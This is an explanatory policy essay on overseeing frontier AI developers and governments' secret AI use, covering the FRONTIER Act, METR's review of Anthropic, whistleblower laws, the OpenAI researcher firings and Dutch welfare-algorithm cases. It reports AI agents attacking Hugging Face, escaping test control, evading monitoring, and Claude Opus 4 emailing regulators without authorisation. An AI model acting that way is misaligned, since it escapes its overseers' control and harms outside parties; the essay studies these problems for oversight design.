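The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred it to two committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, and nothing more had happened as of September. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

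### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR, one of the two nonprofits that later examined the OpenAI incident, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This is the best example so far of an outsider looking inside an AI company, and it did not depend on any of these laws. The speedup matters for loss of control because a company that improves its models much faster than before has less time to notice what is wrong with them.

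METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and included 15 interviews. Anthropic let METR see test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, its own forecasts, and a private version of a risk report it had published in August.

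In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and they found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months.

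The team also wrote that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. An inspector with six days, the time OpenAI allowed after the Hugging Face breach, might have finished while still holding one of the earlier views. Interviews alone would also have been misleading. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the doubling METR inferred from the data.

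Access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. Anthropic publicly put the speedup at less than a factor of two, but in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

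Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration at roughly a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took the new findings to show that they had crossed it. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had seen only the redacted report.) On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models. It had told investors the week before that it might do so soon, so METR's report may have had little effect on the timing.

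### What Anthropic blacked out

The agreement let Anthropic redact anything not already public, and let METR tell readers about the redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the losses included the analysis of bottlenecks, which a reader would most want when judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

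Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster, which would worsen the danger METR was warning about.

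That is a good reason to keep the details out of a public report, but not to withhold them from a regulator, and McCandlish did not claim otherwise. Nothing public suggests that any American official had a right to the missing evidence. The FRONTIER Act would let companies redact the public version for similar reasons, but they would have to justify each kind of redaction, and the Under Secretary and the attorney general could read the original.

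Openness has other drawbacks. Every inspector with access to a model's weights is another person a foreign intelligence service can bribe or hack. Publishing a safety test may put it into the training data of later models, which could then pass it without being any safer. Disclosure can also hurt the companies that look hardest for problems, as Anthropic did, because competitors that don't look have nothing embarrassing to disclose.

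These drawbacks are a reason to match the information to the audience. If a model gets out of its test environment, a regulator needs to know how it did so, while most voters need to know only that it happened, how long the company took to notice, and whether anyone has checked the fix.

### Who chooses the inspector?

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it acknowledges that they give it access and free use of their models. It has also been willing to criticize them. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic invited METR back, but a company that disliked a review could decline to do so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google,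 Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily.

The FRONTIER Act would give inspectors a legal right of access, but the companies they inspect would hire them. Fathom, an organization that campaigns for independent verification of AI, argues that competition among inspectors will improve their methods and that the threat of losing their licenses will keep them honest.

Competition can also reward leniency. Suppose each licensed inspector has an independent 80% chance of flagging a particular weakness. If the government assigned an inspector at random, it would learn of the weakness 80% of the time. If the company can instead choose among five inspectors and can tell in advance which would overlook the weakness, the government learns of it only when all five would flag it, which happens 33% of the time. With ten inspectors, that falls to 11%.

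*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports good experimental evidence about outside inspection from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random, drew a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

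The experiment changed several things at once, and rechecking a chimney is easier than rechecking a judgment about catastrophic risk. But Congress could copy the payment and assignment rules without resolving any scientific questions, by charging developers a fee and letting the Under Secretary assign the inspectors. The bill does neither, though it does forbid conflicts of interest. For the separate yearly audit of whether a company follows its own framework, it also forbids payment that depends on the result.

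### Deeks's double black box

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. As a result, all three do little to help citizens watch a government's most secret uses of AI, although they do help governments watch companies.

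The law professor Ashley Deeks, a former legal adviser to the US National Security Council, calls this problem the double black box. The outer box is official secrecy. Citizens cannot see into a classified program, so they rely on a few people with clearances, such as members of Congress, judges and inspectors general, to inspect it for them. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its operators may not understand. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks argues that even the people with clearances may therefore be unable to tell whether what they find is lawful or whether it works.

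Suppose an American intelligence agency starts using an AI system to choose whose communications its analysts should read. The House and Senate intelligence committees can't oversee the system unless they know about it. The law requires the executive to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but an agency might regard the system as a software upgrade to a program the committees already know about, and not report it. In the most sensitive cases of covert action (secret operations abroad that the government intends to deny), the president can limit notice to eight members of Congress.

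Legislators then have to understand what they are told. In July 2003, after a briefing on the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney," could not consult his staff, and so could not evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. An AI system would have been even harder for him to evaluate.

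Even if staff can get involved, each committee has only a few dozen, and they oversee 18 agencies. Three of them working full-time, at five minutes per decision, could review about 5,760 of the system's decisions a month. A random sample of that size is enough to find a common error. But if serious failures were as rare as the ones in Anthropic's test runs, about one in 47,000, the sample would have only a 12% chance of including one.

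The staff could ask the agency why the system selected a particular person, but the agency may not know, so testing the system might work better. For example, they could change only the nationality in a file and see whether the person's ranking changes. In that sense, Deeks's inner box is easier to open than it sounds, because the staff can detect discrimination without understanding the model's internal workings. But the committee would need a copy of the system, secure computers and engineers with clearances. Even then, these tests could miss a secret loyalty.

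A thorough inquiry takes years. The Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation program in 2009, after President Barack Obama ended it. Committee staff reviewed more than six million pages, and at one point CIA officers searched the computers the staff were using. The committee published a summary in December 2014. An agency that updated its AI model twice a year would have used about ten versions in that time.

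Members who do find something may be unable to tell anyone. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, in a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was false but could not reveal why, and the public found out three months later from Edward Snowden. (The protections for people who report such things are the subject of the next section.)

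Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest uses of AI in national security like covert action, requiring the president to approve each one and notify the committees. That would address the first difficulty, learning that a system exists. Larger technical staffs would help with the next two. Once convinced, the committees have real power, because they write the annual bill that authorizes intelligence spending and can refuse to let an agency spend money on a system.

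Britain's equivalent, the Intelligence and Security Committee, is weaker in one respect, because the prime minister can keep material out of its published reports and decides when they are ready to publish. The committee sent the prime minister its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the report wasn't published until July 2020, after a general election.

### Inspectors the president can fire

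Congress has partly made up for its own lack of staff by putting inspectors general inside the agencies. These inspectors can read classified files and question employees, and they report to both Congress and the head of the agency.

On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general by email, including those at the Defense Department and Veterans Affairs, which had the most high-impact uses of AI of any department in the 2026 count. The law required 30 days' notice to Congress and specific reasons, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the firings were illegal but declined to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give notice and fire them again a month later. The offices still exist, and most of their staff kept working. But an inspector general considering an investigation that would embarrass the White House now knows that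 they might be fired for it.

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can no longer count on shielding the members of an AI commission from dismissal by the president. It could instead put an inspector in the legislative branch, as the Foundation for American Innovation proposes. The president cannot fire the head of the Government Accountability Office, which is part of that branch. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Such an office could inspect a government AI system and publish its findings, but it could not license companies, fine them or order a system shut down.

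Under current law, an American inspector can hardly have both independence from the president and the power to stop what they inspect. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, for example, could license inspectors but could be fired for licensing one the president disliked. The best available arrangement may be for an office under Congress to do the inspecting and for several other offices, including state attorneys general, to have the power to act on what it finds.

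### Why some autocrats publish

Autocrats could avoid most of these problems by disclosing nothing, yet some disclose a good deal. James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland, who created the transparency index that Annaka used, have studied why. *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* (2015) found that autocracies which publish more economic data face more mass protest, because people who can all see that the economy is doing badly expect others to join them. But disclosure seems to protect rulers against their own elites. A general planning a coup has to worry that a well-informed public will use the chaos to remove the elites along with the ruler. In later work, the three found that personal dictators and rulers long in power, who are the least threatened, disclose less.

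Rulers also publish information to monitor their subordinates. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied what happened when China replaced local officials' air pollution readings with automatic monitors that sent data directly to the central government and the public. They found that measured levels of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35%, although satellite data showed no such change in the air. Local officials had been understating the pollution, and the central government was willing to accept the embarrassment of publishing the new readings to learn by how much.

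Local interests can still hinder disclosure. *Undermining Authoritarian Innovation* (2014), by Peter Lorentzen, Pierre Landry and John Yasuda, found that Chinese cities dominated by large industrial companies were slower to publish the pollution data that the central government wanted, especially if the biggest company was a heavy polluter. A city that depends on one successful AI lab might be just as protective of it.

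China's registration rules for AI services fit this pattern, since they require companies to tell the central government what they are offering. On this evidence, an autocracy might well require automatic incident reports from its AI developers, and even publish some of them, if its leaders thought that companies or provinces were hiding failures. Doing so would strengthen state control. The government would be much less likely to publish how its security services use AI, because any failures there would be the leadership's own.

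AI could also weaken a ruler's reasons for openness. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin found in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009) that dictators with little oil tolerate a freer press, apparently because they need competent officials and use journalists to check on them. A ruler who believed that an AI system could check on officials instead would have less use for journalists, who are also among the people most likely to notice the system's mistakes.

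## Do whistleblower protections help, and who can use them?

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His office had subpoenaed the company in September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the problem and that the lawsuit singled it out. No court has tested the allegations.

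An official like California Attorney General Bonta needs help from people who witnessed the events under investigation. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. But OpenAI had announced in July that its own security team discovered the activity. Some of its engineers presumably know which account is right. Classified programs are even harder to investigate, since outsiders may not know there is anything to subpoena.

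Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, but much of what AI insiders worry about is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that these laws did not cover most of the risks they feared. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it. The paper also discusses a hypothetical employee who saw in advance that OpenAI's test environment was unsafe and warned the government. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that person.

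### How often insiders catch wrongdoing

The best evidence about insiders comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main financial regulator, 7%. In *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) cite a 2007 report that credits whistleblowers with 43% and professional auditors with 19%. The estimates may differ because the sources define fraud differently, but in both, insiders exposed more fraud than auditors did.

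Of the employee whistleblowers whom Dyck and his colleagues could name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly after speaking up.

It is harder to show that legal protection leads more people to report. Congress strengthened protection for corporate whistleblowers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the Enron scandal, but Dyck and his colleagues found no later rise in the share of frauds that employees exposed. One reason may be that the protection rarely worked. The law professor Richard Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that in the first three years, only 3.6% of Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblowers won in the Labor Department's initial decisions, and 6.5% of those who appealed won before a department judge.

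Money seems to have had more effect. In health care, where a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such lawsuits were unavailable. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers filed more safety complaints after their state raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. Rewards may also deter wrongdoing. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) estimates that the SEC's reward program made fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the companies it newly exposed to whistleblowers.

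These rewards would be hard to copy for AI. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. The same share of the largest ordinary fine under California's SB 53 would be $100,000 to $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. A warning that prevents an accident might not lead to a fine.

Fraud also differs from a loss of control over AI because someone in the company nearly always knows about a fraud. When Britain's AI institute tested its agents, nobody knew for three days what the agents were doing. Whistleblowers can't report behavior that no one has noticed, but they can report that no one is monitoring the AI.

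### Three sets of rules for AI companies

California has protections in force, the European Union has extended its general whistleblower law to AI, and Congress is considering a bill.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Risk staff for dangers; any employee for violations of law | Employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for it | Current and former employees and contractors |
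| What they may report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of law | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Violations of federal law; poor responses to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced system |
| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Company channels, public authorities; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
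| Remedy | Lawsuit, injunction, legal fees; $10,000 fine | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and every employee, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 limited the main protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version on the grounds that some people might use wider protection unfairly and expose trade secrets. That worry is reasonable, but it is a better argument for limiting who can receive reports than for limiting who is protected, because a contractor who reports to the attorney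 general has not disclosed anything to a competitor.

SB 53, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects risk staff who reasonably believe that a danger exists. This does not support the newspaper's further claim that employees are generally protected only after harm has occurred. But the danger of a single incident counts only if the incident would be bad enough to meet the law's threshold for a catastrophe. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that nobody can estimate such numbers well for a new technology. It also notes that SB 53 does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety testing.

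Employees outside the safety teams can still report violations of the law, including SB 53's disclosure rules. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Any OpenAI employee with reasonable cause to believe this could have reported it to the attorney general without having to estimate how many people might die.

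SB 53's protections are strongest once a case reaches court. An employee has to show only that their report more likely than not contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence," that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees.

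The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive does not protect warnings about dangers in general, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. The European Commission's AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. Unlike the American rules, the directive sometimes protects people who go public, for example if the authorities have not acted within three months (six in some cases) or if the danger to the public is imminent. Its main limitation is that it works through the laws of EU countries, and most people who build frontier models work elsewhere.

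The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover contractors and would not require a catastrophe, but its wording is a little narrower than its supporters suggest. Besides reports of legal violations and security lapses, it would protect reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. An employee who reported a danger that managers were already investigating might have to argue that the investigation was inadequate. Complaints would start at the Labor Department under the same burden-of-proof rules as Sarbanes-Oxley cases, so Moberly's findings are a warning. However, whistleblowers could take their cases to a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days.

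It is unclear whether the bill will pass. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Sayidali and colleagues report that he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defense bill was also unresolved in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them.

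AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to protect public disclosure too, when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This would bring the bill closer to the European rules. Protecting public disclosure matters most when the government already knows about the danger and prefers not to act.

### Staff with security clearances

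An intelligence officer who discovers that an AI system is choosing surveillance targets unlawfully cannot use any of these three laws. The main American whistleblower law for federal employees also excludes the intelligence agencies. A 1998 law gives their staff a separate procedure for reporting an "urgent concern" about classified activities to Congress.

The officer first goes to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the officer can go directly to the committees, but must first tell the agency head and follow the agency's security instructions. An urgent concern can be a serious flaw as well as a crime, but not a disagreement about policy, so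 the law could cover a malfunctioning AI system.

The whistleblower process eventually worked in a case that involved the president. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice, but Atkinson told the intelligence committees that it existed, and they got it in late September. Trump fired Atkinson the following April. Congress learned of the complaint partly because Atkinson was willing to lose his job, and inspectors general have had more reason to fear for theirs since the mass firing of 2025.

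Congress and President Obama later added rules against retaliation, but intelligence officers generally must seek relief inside the executive branch instead of in court. Those who go to the press can face prosecution. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, complained through official channels about a surveillance program he thought wasteful and illegal, and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. Their case largely collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but he had already lost his career.

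Under the military's own rules, service members may speak to Congress or an inspector general, and employees of Pentagon contractors may tell either about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several frontier developers have Pentagon contracts, so some of their staff may already have federal protection of the kind Grassley wants to create. This protection excludes work for intelligence agencies, which have separate rules, and the first AI researcher to rely on it would be taking a risk.

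### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped popularize the idea of "pacing" AI development, which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed in July.

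According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the fired employees each described being given a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

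In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he believed the company had really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

OpenAI denied this. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It also said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' parting letter. The researchers had asked it to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with outsiders.

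According to a later report, The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak about a feature of its Astra model that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their conversations on the messaging app Signal were set to disappear. The researchers deny being the source. Disappearing messages could be a sign of guilt, but they are also an ordinary precaution for people who work on secret technology.

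Public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and both could be partly true, since someone can be right about safety and still mishandle confidential files. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't easily publish. But he thinks the company has earned suspicion, because another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, credibly says it fired him on a pretext in 2024 after he took security concerns to the board.

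The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever the reason for them. Wang said she worried that staff would now be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on. METR needed interviews as well as data at Anthropic. Even an inspector with a legal right to interview employees will learn less if those employees think the last people who talked to an inspector were fired for it.

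### Would any of the laws have protected them?

SB 53 probably covers all three, since they worked on safety. It would protect Korbak's warnings to his managers if he reasonably believed that losing the ability to monitor agents created a catastrophic risk. That is at least arguable, because the definition of catastrophic risk in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* includes a model that evades its developer's control. If he could show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway, whereas now it can decline to discuss the details.

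But SB 53 would not clearly protect conversations with METR. The law lists who employees may report to, and outside evaluators are not on the list. It also does not protect the researchers' public posts. Grassley's bill would not have helped much with either, even if Congress had passed it. The EU rules might have protected a public warning if the danger was imminent, but only for someone covered by a European country's law.

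Grassley's bill would have helped if the researchers had gone to Congress, because it explicitly protects disclosures to any member. Representative Greg Casar told reporters that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers and that he would demand answers, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. SB 53 mentions only a "federal authority," and LawAI doubts that this term would include Casar.

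Lawmakers could close the biggest gap with a one-line change that adds approved outside auditors to the list of people employees may share information with. Auditors who sign confidentiality agreements are less likely than reporters to reveal trade secrets, so Gandhi's objection has less force here. Without this change, a company can invite auditors in to satisfy the public and then punish the employees who help those auditors most.

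### China pays some of its whistleblowers

In September 2019, China's cabinet, the State Council, called for generous rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations and major hazards. It called them *chuishaoren*, a literal translation of "whistleblower." Work-safety rules from 2018 already offered up to 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) for reporting a major hazard and up to 500,000 yuan for exposing an accident a company had hidden. SB 53 and Grassley's bill offer no rewards.

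On December 30, 2019, an eye doctor in Wuhan named Li Wenliang warned former classmates in a private chat group about patients with an illness like SARS. Screenshots spread online. On January 3 the police made him sign a statement that he had made false comments and disturbed public order. He caught COVID-19 and died on February 7. In March, after a public outcry, national investigators found the reprimand improper, and the police withdrew it.

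The two policies are consistent if the government mainly wants information to reach its own officials. An employee who tells a ministry about a hidden explosion helps Beijing supervise a local company, while someone who tells the public, or even a few friends, may start a discussion that Beijing does not control. The authorities treated Li's warning as a rumor even though he was not trying to report anyone.

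A similar reward scheme for AI could work well against companies. An engineer who knew a lab in Hangzhou had hidden an AI agent's escape could earn more than a year's pay by reporting it, and the central government would have good reason to take the report seriously. China's rules on generative AI already let users complain to the authorities about services that break the law, but the government does not seem to offer comparable rewards for reporting a loss of control. The scheme would work less well if reports went first to a city government that wanted to protect its lab.

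Whistleblowing in China can work against officials, but it would not work against the leadership. In April 2003 the military surgeon Jiang Yanyong told the press that Beijing's hospitals had many more SARS cases than the health minister admitted. His letter reached foreign reporters, and within weeks the party dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing. In 2004 he wrote to the country's leaders asking them to admit that the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square was wrong, and they detained him for about seven weeks.

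If Chinese leaders ordered an AI system to track their rivals within the party, an engineer who objected could report it only to people who answered to those leaders. The same would be true if the leaders had approved a dangerous military system and did not want to hear that it was failing. In the United States, the officer who complained about Trump in 2019 could turn to the House, because the opposition controlled it.

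### Should a government's AI report its own users?

If AI systems replace many of the officials who would have leaked information or refused orders, governments could try to find another source for the information that leaks provided. The automatic updates to Congress that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest would be a start. More ambitiously, the systems could look for abuses and report them.

AI models have already engaged in a form of whistleblowing without permission. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a test in which the model found evidence of faked trial data at a fictional drug company and emailed regulators. The testers had told it to act boldly and given it an email account, but nobody had asked it to contact anyone outside the company. In the constitution it published for its models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them to rule out unauthorized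 whistleblowing for now, partly because their judgment is not good enough.

False alarms would be a serious problem even if AI systems had much better judgment. Suppose a department's AI handles a million tasks a day, of which ten involve real abuse. If the system reports 90% of the abuses and wrongly reports one in 1,000 of the other tasks, Congress will receive about nine real reports and 1,000 false ones every day. The intelligence committees' small staffs could not investigate them all. Another AI could sort the reports, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

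An official who wanted to discredit a rival might also fool the AI by planting a few incriminating emails for it to find, and a foreign intelligence service might do the same to make an agency disclose secrets. A human whistleblower can be fooled too, but usually knows the people involved and can ask around before contacting Congress.

These problems mostly come from asking the AI to decide what counts as abuse. Congress could instead require automatic reports of specific events, such as someone turning off a system's logs, changing its standing instructions or using it in a domestic criminal investigation. The system would only have to detect these events, and its reports would not accuse anyone. Congressional staff with security clearances would decide what to investigate.

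A president would probably object that this takes away control of the executive branch and exposes confidential deliberations. The constitutional argument is stronger against reports of what officials discussed than against a count of how often they switched off the logs. Another objection, about safety, is that a system trained to bypass its operators might do so for bad reasons, and engineers have spent 2026 trying to stop AI agents from contacting outsiders on their own initiative. Automatic reports that a law specifies in advance are much less worrying, since the operators would know exactly what the system would send and to whom.

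Officials who know about the requirement can also avoid it. Anyone planning something illegal could use a different model, perhaps an open-weight one running on an agency's own computers, and no report would reach Congress. To prevent this, the requirement would have to cover every AI system an agency uses, and Congress would probably still need a human to tell it about any that were left out.

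## Can courts correct a government's use of AI in time?

A single judge can order an agency to stop misusing AI within days, while Congress can hold hearings on the misuse for months without ending it. This is why people in democracies tend to assume that the courts would step in if a government misused AI.

Judges can correct a government's use of AI only if somebody sues. American federal courts will hear the case only if that person has standing, meaning a real or imminent injury that the court could remedy. The person usually needs to know that the government used an AI system on them. For the lawsuit to work, the government must also have broken an existing rule and be willing to obey the court's order.

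Secrecy can prevent courts from ruling on whether a government program is legal. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The government kept secret whose conversations it was listening to, so the challengers could not show that theirs were among them, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. Anyone an intelligence agency's AI picked out for surveillance would have the same problem.

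Courts have done more to correct governments' use of welfare software, partly because people notice when a government demands money from them. The three best-known cases involved systems much simpler than a frontier model, so we can learn more from them about courts than about AI.

### The fraud detector that lost in court

From 2014, Dutch law let government agencies combine 17 kinds of data on people, including their jobs, debts, benefits and housing. Software called SyRI (System Risk Indication) then flagged those who might be committing fraud. Parliament passed the law with no votes against it, although the data protection authority had criticized the plan. Agencies used SyRI mainly in poor neighborhoods. In June 2019 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that SyRI had not uncovered any new fraud.

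Civil rights groups sued in March 2018. Dutch law lets organizations sue in the public interest, so the groups did not need to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged. That would have been hard, because the government did not have to tell people it had flagged them.

The Dutch government refused to disclose how its SyRI software assessed risk. Because the judges could not check how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated, the district court in The Hague ruled on February 5, 2020, that the law authorizing the software had too few safeguards and breached the right to private life. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

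This is about the best result that an opponent of secret government software could hope for, but the ruling came six years after the law took effect.

### Judges who sided with the tax office

During the same years, other Dutch judges worsened a disaster over childcare benefits. The tax authority paid the benefits in advance and checked them afterwards. If parents had missed part of their own contribution or some paperwork, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a self-learning model helped choose which applications officials should check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The harsh repayment rule then ruined parents whom the model had helped select.

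In 2014 the Dutch tax authority cut off childcare benefits to about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Many parents went to court and lost. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law required repayment in full. The judges also worked from incomplete files, because the tax authority had withheld documents.

The national ombudsman concluded in August 2017 that the authority had treated the Eindhoven families unfairly and should compensate them, but the authority did not. Reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws kept publishing documents, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that the same law allowed smaller, proportionate repayments. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and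 criticized the judges, among others. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister won the election that March.

Early estimates put the number of affected parents at 26,000. By 2025 the government had recognized more than 40,000.

These parents had the right to sue and knew about the debts. They lost because for years judges interpreted an unclear law in the government's favor, so a faster court would not have helped them.

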